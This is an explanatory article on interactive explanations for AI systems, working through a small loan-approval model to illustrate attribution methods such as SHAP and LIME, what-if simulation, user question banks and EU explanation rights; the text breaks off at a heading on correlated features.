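# Interactive explanations for users of AI systems: visualisations, natural-language answers, what-if simulation and user feedback

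## What an interactive explanation is, and the ideas it rests on

An interactive explanation is an account of an AI system's output that a person can question. The person might open a chart of the factors that counted towards a decision, change one of the facts to see how the output changes, ask a follow-up question, inspect part of the system's internal state, or correct the system when it is wrong. Interactive explanations are part of explainable AI (XAI), a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The subject draws on psychology and interface design as much as on machine learning. People who need such explanations include doctors reading risk scores, loan applicants whom a bank has turned down, and anyone who asks a chatbot why it recommended one hotel over another.

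### A loan model and the basic terms

A model, in this field, is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and computes an output. Most models get their numbers from training on past cases. The following one, with invented numbers, is small enough to work through by hand:

z = −2 + 0.8 × income − 0.05 × debt ratio + 0.2 × years of credit history

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Income is in thousands of euros a month and the debt ratio is in percent. The first line calculates a score, z, which can be any number, and the second converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The model approves applicants with a probability of at least 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0 or more. The first test case is an applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month, with a debt ratio of 40 percent and two years of credit history. The second is an average applicant, who earns 4,000 euros a month,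 with a debt ratio of 30 percent and five years of credit history.

| | Applicant (3, 40, 2) | Average applicant (4, 30, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Income | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| Debt ratio | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Credit history | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Score z | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability of approval | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Decision | refuse | approve |

Income, debt ratio and years of credit history are the model's features. The number by which the model multiplies a feature is the feature weight, so income has a weight of 0.8. The prediction is the output for one case, such as the 0.23 that leads to the applicant's refusal. (The word is a convention. Nobody is forecasting anything about this applicant except what the formula will return.)

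Most users do not distinguish the model from the screens around it as engineers do. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) warns that when people comment on "the system", they often mean the model, the explanation and the interface together, while developers take the comment to be about the model's variables or accuracy. For example, an applicant who complains that the AI "doesn't give me enough to go on" may want a better page, in which case changing the model would not help.

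A global explanation describes how the whole model behaves. For example, every extra thousand euros of monthly income adds 0.8 to the score, whoever the applicant is. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as that an extra thousand would raise this applicant's probability from 0.23 to 0.40, which is still a refusal. With a formula this simple, it is easy to get from one explanation to the other. In a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weights, the effect of a feature can vary greatly between cases, so a local explanation for one applicant may be a poor guide to the prediction for another.

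*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box explanation as one that shows a model's internal workings, and a black-box explanation as one that shows only how outputs follow from inputs. The table above is a white-box explanation of the refusal. A list of twenty past applicants with the decision next to each would be a black-box explanation of the same model, even though the model itself is transparent. Software libraries often use the two terms differently. In AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit described in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a "white-box explainer" is a program that needs access to the model's internals. One of these explainers reports which inputs were enough to produce the result and which had to be absent, but it doesn't show the user how the model computes.

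A mental model is the user's own picture of how the system behaves. For example, the refused applicant might wrongly believe that the bank's software turns down everyone who earns less than 4,000 euros.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Suppose a letter tells the applicant that the refusal was due to frequent job changes. A bank clerk would find this plausible, but it is false because job history is not one of the three features. Some researchers, including Chromik and Butz in *Human-XAI Interaction*, call this property fidelity. Their review of 91 publications includes an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no content still gave people a soothing sense of having understood. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

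A three-feature formula is much simpler than a language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, and some of the difficulties in later sections do not arise with it. Cheng and colleagues chose a linear model for their experiment for reasons that also apply here. Linear models are widely used, researchers often use them to approximate a complicated model near a single case, and it was still unclear whether ordinary people could understand even these supposedly readable models.

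### Static and interactive explanations

Arya and colleagues call an explanation static if it does not change in response to the person receiving it, and interactive if that person can drill down or ask for other kinds of explanation until satisfied. The table of the applicant's four terms, printed in a refusal letter, is static, and nothing in it contradicts the applicant's theory about the 4,000-euro threshold. If the same model is available through a page with adjustable inputs, the applicant can leave income at 3, lower the debt ratio from 40 to 10, and see the score rise to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57. The model now approves the application, so this one test refutes the theory.

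The border between static and interactive explanations is a little blurry. Chromik and Butz describe a music recommender with a "Why?" button beside each suggestion. One click opens a simple bar chart, and another opens a scatter plot comparing several recommendations on several attributes. The designers prepared both charts in advance, but the user decides how much of the explanation to see. This already counts as a modest form of interaction under Arya and colleagues' definition.

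Cheng and colleagues compared interactive and static explanations of a model that uses fifteen attributes to sort graduate-school applicants into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept. They built two interactive interfaces, in which users could change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision, and two static ones, in which users scrolled through a fixed set of profiles. One interface of each type was white-box, with a coloured bar that showed how the weighted attributes added up, and the other was black-box. Among 199 online participants, the interactive versions improved both scores on a quiz about the algorithm and participants' sense that they understood it, while the white-box versions improved only the quiz scores. The interactive versions also took longer to use, and neither feature changed how much participants trusted the algorithm. The experiment measured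 how well participants understood a model that did not affect their own lives, so it does not show whether better understanding would lead to better decisions.

Interactive designs were nonetheless in the minority for a long time. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, reviewed 53 publications from 2000 to 2022 that involved users in studying explanation interfaces. They classed 24 of the interfaces as interactive, and only two of those as allowing anything like conversation.

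### Five families of techniques

The techniques for building interactive explanations fall into five families, according to what the user can do.

- Showing inputs and weights: the interface displays what went into an output and how much each part counted, either by exposing the formula or through attribution methods, which estimate each feature's share in one prediction.
- What-if simulation: the user changes an input and sees the model's new output. In a close relative, the counterfactual explanation, the system itself searches for a change that would have produced a different output.
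- Natural-language answers: the user asks in ordinary words and gets a reply in ordinary words, which may come from explanation software behind a dialogue interface or from a language model's description of its own behaviour.
- Views of internal workings: the user looks at a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input, and in some tools can alter them.
- User correction: the user's feedback changes the model itself.

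A 2023 review divides interactive explanations differently, into selective, mutable and dialogic ones. Real interfaces often combine several families. For example, the adjustable version of Cheng and colleagues' coloured bar belongs to the first two.

User correction differs somewhat from the other forms of interactive explanation. Chromik and Butz classify the literature by the kind of interaction each interface offers. They distinguish interaction as dialogue, which leaves the model unchanged, from interaction as control, in which the explanation shows people what to adjust. In *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on how people interact with AI systems and found that only a few studies let users change how the AI works. Most offered users only an explanation or, occasionally, a way to contest the decision.

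### Why researchers expected interaction to help

Much of the argument comes from the study of how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. A central idea in the survey is the psychologist Denis Hilton's conversational model, which splits explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened, then conveys it to a particular person. The second stage succeeds only if it closes a gap in that person's knowledge.

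The gap an explanation has to fill can differ even when the causes are the same. The refused applicant may ask "why was I refused?" while thinking of a neighbour on the same income who got a loan. Income then doesn't answer the question, however large its term in the formula. Miller calls the alternative the asker has in mind a foil, and argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened instead of the foil. Someone explaining the refusal in person can ask the applicant what the foil is, while the writer of a printed letter has to guess.

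Experiments show that people adapt their explanations to what they think the listener already knows. Miller describes one by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about a boy named George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. Some participants believed the listener already knew about George, while others believed the listener knew about the fight. Both groups chose causes they thought the listener didn't know.

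Irrelevant details can weaken the effect of relevant ones, which counts against a static explanation that includes everything and lets readers pick out what they lack. In a study of this dilution effect, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades, telling some that the student worked 3 hours a week and others 31. When they added irrelevant details about the student, both groups' predictions moved towards the middle. The effect vanished in a later study in which participants learned that the details were a random selection, so the likely cause is that people assume whatever they are told must be relevant. On this evidence, a chart of all fifteen admissions attributes would tire readers, and the attributes that hardly count would also weaken the effect of the important ones.

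An explanation can be interactive without speech. Miller points out that a user can ask a question by clicking on part of a picture, and that a picture can answer it. But the experts interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) did want to talk. They were 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers, all of whom already used attribution methods. The policy researchers worked with models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. Of the 26 interviewees, 24 disliked having no way to follow up on an explanation, and 25 thought it important to be able to hold a full conversation with the model. Many imagined treating the model like a colleague whose diagnosis they wanted to understand. Because they were only imagining such a tool, their answers are good evidence that one-off charts frustrated them but much weaker evidence that dialogue would solve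 the problem. In addition, 24 wanted to be told how accurate the explanation itself was, which has little to do with dialogue.

Closing gaps suits users who know what information they lack, but a user who has misread a chart sees no gap to report and may never ask the question that would expose the mistake. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an interview study designed around this difference between missing information and misreading. Participants first interpret several explanations of an AI score for one applicant, Alex, one at a time. They then return to the same questions with all the explanations available, try to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone, and finally ask a conversational system questions. The extra explanations should repair errors caused by missing information, but they might not be enough to correct a misreading of the first chart.

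### From WHY and HOW to chatbots

Interactive explanation is older than most of machine learning. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections by chaining together hand-written if-then rules. Edward Shortliffe, one of its builders, added a RULE command for debugging. It displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by members of the MYCIN project, recounts how the group realised that translating the rule into English would partly justify to a physician the question the program was asking. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a HOW command.

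*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example of a consultation with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule that needs this fact: given what the consultation has already established about the organism, an infection from outside hospital would be strong evidence, weighted at 0.8, for a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up one level in the reasoning and shows why the program needs to identify the family. HOW moves down instead, showing the grounds for something already established. When the physician asks how the program knows the result of a laboratory stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered.

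These answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the text was a translation of the rule that the program was running. But the rules did not contain the medical reasons behind them, so MYCIN could not tell a student why a rule held. Its builders also admit that it "had no sense of dialogue", so users had to state the subject in full in every question and could not refer back to what came before.

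Systems built around 1990 tried to fix that second fault. Alison Cawsey's EDGE and a system by Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris kept a record of what the user seemed to know and planned explanations step by step. EDGE also handled interruptions as small dialogues of their own. Both systems were designed more for tutoring or advice than for explaining an AI's own decisions, and the evaluation of EDGE was anecdotal. Even so, Miller judged in 2017 that newer work on explaining machine learning had not caught up with them on interaction. He guessed that this was because early researchers were explaining rules that people could more or less read already, while later researchers had to focus on getting any simplified account out of a neural network.

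The toolkits of the late 2010s fit that diagnosis. AI Explainability 360, which IBM Research released in 2019, bundled eight explanation algorithms, and Arya and colleagues compared it with eight other packages, including InterpretML, Alibi and DALEX. Their guide to choosing a method is a decision tree that distinguishes static from interactive explanations. In their examples, a loan officer, a refused applicant and a bank executive all get static explanations. They acknowledge that the toolkit, like much of the literature at the time, concentrates on static explanations.

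Language models have since made conversation the easy part of building an interactive explanation. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers still study explanations as fixed objects, while the public encounters them during chats. They illustrate the gap with a hospital readmission score, shown once as a bar chart and once as an exchange of questions and answers. Their position paper uses composite scenarios, and the most useful one gives a reason for caution about dialogue. David, planning a weekend trip, asks a travel assistant why it picked a destination. The assistant correctly replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors, and the answer satisfies him. But he cannot tell whether these preferences shaped the recommendation or the model assembled them afterwards into a reason that sounds right.

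## Finding out who is asking and what they need to know

Designers of an interactive explanation first need to decide who will use it and which question it has to answer, because the choice of technique depends on both. A data scientist at the bank and the refused applicant might both ask why the loan model returned a score of −1.2. The data scientist is probably checking whether the weights make sense, so a list of weights is useful. The same list doesn't help the applicant, who wants to know what to do next.

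### Four audiences

Job titles indicate roughly what people need from an explanation, but it is more useful to ask what they can do with it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort people by their goals and knowledge into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects (the people a decision affects). Auditors need much of what developers need, in a more structured form. Ordinary chatbot users don't fit neatly into any of the four groups, so they count here as a separate audience.

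Developers can change the model. The bank's data scientist, for example, may retrain it on other data or drop the credit history feature after finding that its weight penalises young applicants too heavily. Developers need explanations that are detailed and faithful to the model, and will accept ones that are hard to read.

Professionals who use AI advice to make decisions usually can't change the model, but they can follow the advice, override it or look further into the case. A loan officer might notice that the debt ratio of 40 percent includes a loan the applicant has just repaid. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed a designer of a supply-chain tool whose users needed to know why a delay was predicted so they could decide what to do next. The users could do nothing about bad weather, but they might be able to fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call.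 Another designer said that doctors cared most about keeping their workflow intact, so even a good explanation has to be quick to use.

People who are the subject of a decision can correct wrong data, change their circumstances or contest the result. For the loan applicant, the debt ratio is probably the easiest feature to change. Advice to have a longer credit history is nearly useless, because the applicant can only wait for it to lengthen.

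Chatbot users can rephrase a question, add a missing detail, check the answer elsewhere or ignore it, but they often have no training in the subject and nobody to interpret the reply. Mathur and Desai describe Margaret, a 72-year-old whose medication app flags something for her to discuss with her doctor. When she asks why, the app lists how often she reported fatigue, her average blood pressure and a medication adherence score of 61 percent. She reads this twice, puts the phone down and doesn't mention it at her next appointment. The figures are accurate, and a doctor could have used them, but Margaret needed something she could repeat to the doctor. Like David's trip, this is a composite scenario, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

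The same person can belong to different audiences at different times. The loan officer joins the third group when applying for a mortgage.

### The XAI question bank

Needs vary even within one audience. A doctor may want to know about the training data when first using a tool, and about a particular patient's score when it is surprising. Liao and colleagues therefore describe users' needs as questions, and their XAI question bank lists typical ones.

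The researchers first worked out what kinds of explanation existing algorithms could produce, matched each kind to the questions it could answer, and put the questions on cards. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the categories on the cards. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and used the remaining 24 to add five new forms of question, including one about how the system will change over time.

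The question bank has nine main categories. Six are about how the system gets from inputs to outputs, and the table below gives an answer to each for the refused applicant. Most of the techniques come from a later mapping by Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. For "why not", the foil is again the neighbour on the same income who got a loan, this time with a debt ratio of 20 percent and four years of credit history.

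| Question | Suitable techniques | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model decide? | Feature weights; rules or a small decision tree that approximates the model | Each extra 1,000 euros of monthly income adds 0.8 to the score, each point of debt ratio takes off 0.05, each year of credit history adds 0.2, and a score of 0 or more means approval. |
| Why this output? | Attribution; similar cases with the same outcome | Compared with the average applicant, your income lowered the score by 0.8, your credit history by 0.6 and your debt ratio by 0.5. |
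| Why not the other output? | Contrast with a case that had the other outcome | Your neighbour's lower debt ratio adds 1.0 and the longer credit history adds 0.4, which lifts the score from −1.2 to 0.2. |
| How to be that (get a different output)? | Counterfactual explanation | With a debt ratio of 16 percent, the model would have approved you. |
| How to still be this (keep the same output)? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the output | If nothing else changes, the model refuses you at any income below 4,500 euros a month. |
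| What if this input were different? | What-if simulation; a plot of the output against one feature | With a debt ratio of 20 percent, your probability of approval would be 0.45, which is still a refusal. |

The 16 percent here comes from simple algebra, but a larger model needs a search. Conversational systems can also turn the categories into functions that software can call.

The "why" answer and the "how to be that" answer suggest different actions to the applicant. Income accounts for the largest part of the gap to the average applicant, so someone who received only the "why" answer might try to earn more. They would need another 1,500 euros a month, a 50% increase. Paying off debt may well be easier, but the debt ratio ranks last in the attribution.

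The remaining three categories concern the training data, the model's performance, and how to interpret and use its output. The loan formula doesn't show whose past loans the bank trained it on or how often it is wrong, so the bank would have to document these separately.

In the IBM interviews, "why" and "why not" questions often ranked highest, and users of every product asked about particular decisions. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked last, which surprised the researchers. Many designers hesitated to show accuracy figures because lay users struggle to interpret them. Questions about changed inputs did not rank high either, and only three of the users' questions were of this kind. But few commercial products offered such features at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. The interviewees were also designers speaking for their users, all at one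 company. Most worked on tools for analysis and decision support, and an analyst has less reason than someone refused a loan to ask what it would take to get a different answer.

Learning why a model made a prediction can lead a user to ask what it would predict if the inputs changed. One designer tried LIME, a popular attribution method, on a model that predicted clothing sales. She complained that LIME could attribute a poor forecast to a boot cut but left her wondering whether a skinny cut would have sold.

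### Collecting questions from users

Liao and colleagues (2021) built a four-step design process around the question bank. A team collects questions from users, sorts them into categories and ranks them, works with engineers to match the most important categories to explanation techniques, and then tests a design against what the users said they wanted.

They tried this with a team building a system for a large hospital that predicted adverse events such as unplanned hospital stays. The team asked nine doctors and research nurses how they already assessed risk, then had them imagine an AI system doing it and say what they would want to know. The team also asked two important follow-up questions: "Why would you ask that?" and "What would a good answer look like?" The participants produced 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each.

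The participant with 12 questions had worked extensively with AI systems. She asked for a patient's main risk factors, then what change in care might lower the risk and what had worked for similar patients. In the bank's terms, she had moved from "why" to "how to be that", which suggests that professionals do ask about alternatives when they can act on the answer. She also wanted to know which populations the training data covered. When the team asked why, she explained that if a prediction conflicted with her clinical experience, she would want to judge whether to rely more on that experience. She asked for "a cheatsheet", although a full description of the dataset would also have answered her literal question.

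The researchers noticed that people's experience with AI affected the number and variety of questions they asked. One of the ranking methods they suggest, counting the questions in each category, will therefore favour people who already know what to ask. Using the question bank as a checklist can help because, for example, a nurse who would never think to ask about the training data can still say whether it matters once someone brings it up.

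The checklist has had fairly little testing with the public, though. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study users' needs empirically. The 2021 mapping covers models that give predictions or recommendations to support a decision, so a team building explanations for a general chatbot should expect questions that don't fit it.

### What European law requires

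When a decision affects someone in the European Union, the law specifies part of what the explanation must contain. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

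In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the customer's value on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the information.

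The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and it should enable her to contest the decision. The complexity of the processing does not excuse the company from this duty. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

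The Court wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. For the loan applicant, that could be the sentence about a debt ratio of 16 percent. This wording means a national court may accept such an explanation, but it doesn't oblige every lender to offer counterfactuals or a what-if page. The words "actually applied" are stricter, since they in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear and friendly letter about equal weighting would fall short if the real profiling did not weight the data equally.

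Companies can't avoid the duty just by invoking trade secrets. They must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness,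 so if a loan officer made the final decision, the bank would have to explain what part the credit score played in it. No attribution method can determine that from the model alone.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, delayed other parts of the Act, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were behind schedule. The amended timetable, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* copies from the official text, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. For the listed high-risk uses, the postponed rules start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These rules include most of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, so it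 is unclear how far an applicant can rely on Article 86 before then, though the GDPR duty applies in the meantime.

### When everyone gets the developer's explanation

Many explanation algorithms began as tools for inspecting a model during development, as Liao and colleagues point out, so their intended users were often engineers or researchers. If a product team takes one of these algorithms from a software library and shows its output to customers, the customers get an answer to a developer's question.

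In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on failed explanations. They call one kind of failure a mismatch, where the explanation may be faithful but its type, scope or complexity is wrong for the person reading it. They find that most methods reach users without anyone having checked whether they meet those users' needs, and that methods are often chosen because they are popular or easy to implement. One of their examples is a workshop that Wang and colleagues held on an AI diagnosis tool. The tool initially showed doctors which features had contributed to its output, but many doctors said they would prefer to see alternative hypotheses.

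The IBM interviews showed a similar mismatch. Users of all the products asked about individual decisions, but only 37.5 percent of the products explained them, while about two thirds described their data or algorithm in general terms. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to early research that seldom involved people in evaluating explanations and so left users unable to make full use of them. These findings don't give a failure rate for products in general, because Bove and colleagues were looking for failures and the IBM sample was small.

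Disclosing more doesn't necessarily give people the explanation they need. The Austrian expert's list of formula, values and intervals would suit a developer who wanted to reproduce the customer's score, and the customer could have used it to check the company's arithmetic. But someone would still have had to explain to her, in terms she could follow, why she couldn't have a phone contract for 10 euros a month.

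## Showing which inputs mattered and how much

The most common way to explain a score is a bar chart with one bar per feature. The easiest version to build plots the feature weights. In such a chart of the loan model, debt would look negligible, with a weight of −0.05 against 0.8 for income, but only because the model measures debt in percent. If the bank entered 40 percent as 0.4, the weight would have to be −5 to keep every applicant's score the same, and debt would have by far the longest bar.

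An attribution chart removes this dependence on units by multiplying each weight by the distance between the applicant and a baseline. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, the calculation is:

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

For the refused applicant, income contributes 0.8 × (3 − 4) = −0.8, the debt ratio contributes −0.05 × (40 − 30) = −0.5, and credit history contributes 0.2 × (2 − 5) = −0.6. These add up to −1.9, which is this applicant's score of −1.2 minus the average applicant's 0.7.

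### The choice of baseline

The average case is one possible baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, reports that many programs that explain neural networks use a baseline of all zeros. For the loan model, that means comparing the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no credit history. The applicant might prefer a comparison with a neighbour who has the same income and got the loan.

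| | Average applicant | All zeros | Neighbour (3, 20, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.7 | −2.0 | 0.2 |
| Income | −0.8 | +2.4 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Credit history | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Applicant's score | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Although every column is correct, an applicant who sees −0.8 next to "income" will think they earn too little, while one who sees +2.4 will think their income helped. Credit history changes sign too. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign for most features. They regard this as a fault of the method only if researchers omit the baseline or present their result as the only possible one.

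An interface therefore has to show its baseline beside the bars, in words such as "compared with the average applicant". It should also give the unit, because users can easily mistake a bar of −0.8 on the score for a drop of 80 percentage points in the probability.

### SHAP

The simple formula works for the score but not for the probability. Lowering income from 4,000 to 3,000 euros cuts the probability of approval by 0.19 if the other two features are still at their average values, and by 0.17 if they have already been set to the refused applicant's values. Income's share of the refusal therefore depends on the order in which the calculation replaces the average values with the applicant's.

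The game theorist Lloyd Shapley dealt with a similar problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. His answer was to average each player's contribution over all possible orderings. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the idea to machine learning. It became popular after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a version called SHAP. The Shapley value of feature i is:

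φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The calculation for income, with the average applicant as the baseline, has four lines.

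| Features already changed | Probability before | Probability after | Change | Share of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 1/3 |
| Debt ratio | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 1/6 |
| Credit history | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.23 | −0.17 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is −0.19. The same procedure gives −0.11 for debt ratio and −0.14 for credit history, and the sum of −0.44 takes the probability from 0.67 to 0.23. (SHAP strictly starts from the model's average output over many applicants. For the score, that is the same as the average applicant's 0.7, but for the probability it can differ a little.)

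Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's effect. The proof assumes a definition of a "missing" feature, so it doesn't show which baseline to use.

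Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. Three features require 8 runs of the model for each applicant, but the fifteen attributes in Cheng and colleagues' admissions model would require 32,768. Practical software either uses the structure of a particular kind of model, such as decision trees, or estimates the values from a sample.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is slightly older than SHAP and works by sampling. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier without access to its internals. It has five steps:

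1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed or greyed out.
3. Run every copy through the model and record the output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results, using at most a fixed number of parts (often ten), and show its weights to the user.

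With numerical features, the copies have slightly different values instead of missing parts. For copies very close to the refused applicant, the probability on the fitted line would rise by about 0.14 for each extra thousand euros of income. With a thousand euros more, the applicant's probability is 0.37 on the line, whereas the model returns 0.40. A wider neighbourhood would produce a different line, and someone has to choose the width.

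Because the copies are random, two runs on the same applicant can produce different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook this kind of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can measure how well the linear model fits the copies and show the result to the user. Nearly all the doctors and policy researchers whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how accurate an explanation is, and showing this measure would partly meet that demand.

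Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitted coefficients are the Shapley values used in SHAP if its regression gives the copies particular weights. Their Kernel SHAP method uses this result to estimate the values with fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods needed.

Speed matters more in an interactive page than in a printed report. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about 10 minutes to explain one from a large image network. Hardware has improved a lot since then, but a page that recalculates after every click may still need to compute some explanations in advance.

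### Highlighted words and image regions

For text and images, an interface can colour the input itself instead of drawing bars. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94 percent of the test posts, but the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 57.3 percent.

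They also tested whether highlights help people notice such a flaw. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two wrong, first without highlights and then with the image regions that had influenced each one highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. All the students had taken a machine learning course, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without highlights, so some might have spotted the snow anyway.

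A highlight shows where the model found something, but not what it found. The wolf classifier also responded to light backgrounds without snow, so a highlighted patch at the bottom of the picture could mean either snow or a light background. Highlights also can't explain predictions based on properties that have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as retro, which no selection of patches could explain.

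A faster kind of highlighting for neural networks measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. This fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose an applicant earns 12,000 euros a month and is otherwise average. The loan model gives a probability of 0.999, and another thousand euros would barely change it, so by this measure income hardly matters. Yet lowering income to the average would reduce the probability to 0.67. The Integrated Gradients method corrects for this by averaging the response along a path from the baseline to the actual input. Here it would attribute the full difference of 0.33 to income.

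### Curves and models built to be read

A bar shows a feature's effect at one value, while an individual curve plots the model's output for one applicant as that feature varies. The probability reaches 0.5 at a monthly income of 4,500 euros for the refused applicant and 3,125 euros for the average applicant.

A partial dependence curve averages many individual curves. The software sets everyone's income to 1,000 euros, runs the model and averages the outputs, then repeats this for 2,000 euros and so on. The average is easier to read, but it can hide the case the user cares about. At 4,000 euros, the refused applicant's probability would be 0.40 and the average applicant's 0.67. The mean of the two is 0.53, which looks like an approval even though the model would still refuse the first applicant. If a feature raises the output for some people and lowers it for others, the average may be flat.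 Drawing the individual curves faintly behind the average would reveal both problems.

With a generalized additive model, the curves are the model. It has the form:

score = constant + f(income) + g(debt ratio) + h(credit history)

Training can give each of the functions f, g and h any shape. For example, f might rise steeply up to 5,000 euros and then level off. The loan model is the special case in which all three are straight lines. A user can get the exact score by reading one value off each curve and adding the values up. A readable model isn't always less accurate. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), an additive model that predicted people's incomes scored 0.907 on test data, and a less readable model made of many decision trees scored 0.904. But an additive model can't represent an effect that depends on another feature, such as a third bathroom adding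 less value to a one-bedroom flat, unless its builders include a term for that pair of features.

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut*, an interface for exploring additive models, to study how data scientists interpret models. Microsoft describes it as separate but linked views that show the importance of each feature, the feature curves and explanations of single cases. The data scientists had different reasons for interpreting models and adapted their explanations to particular audiences, often trading completeness for simplicity. Some asked to use Gamut in their own work, which suggests that they liked it but doesn't show that they read it correctly.

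### Correlated features

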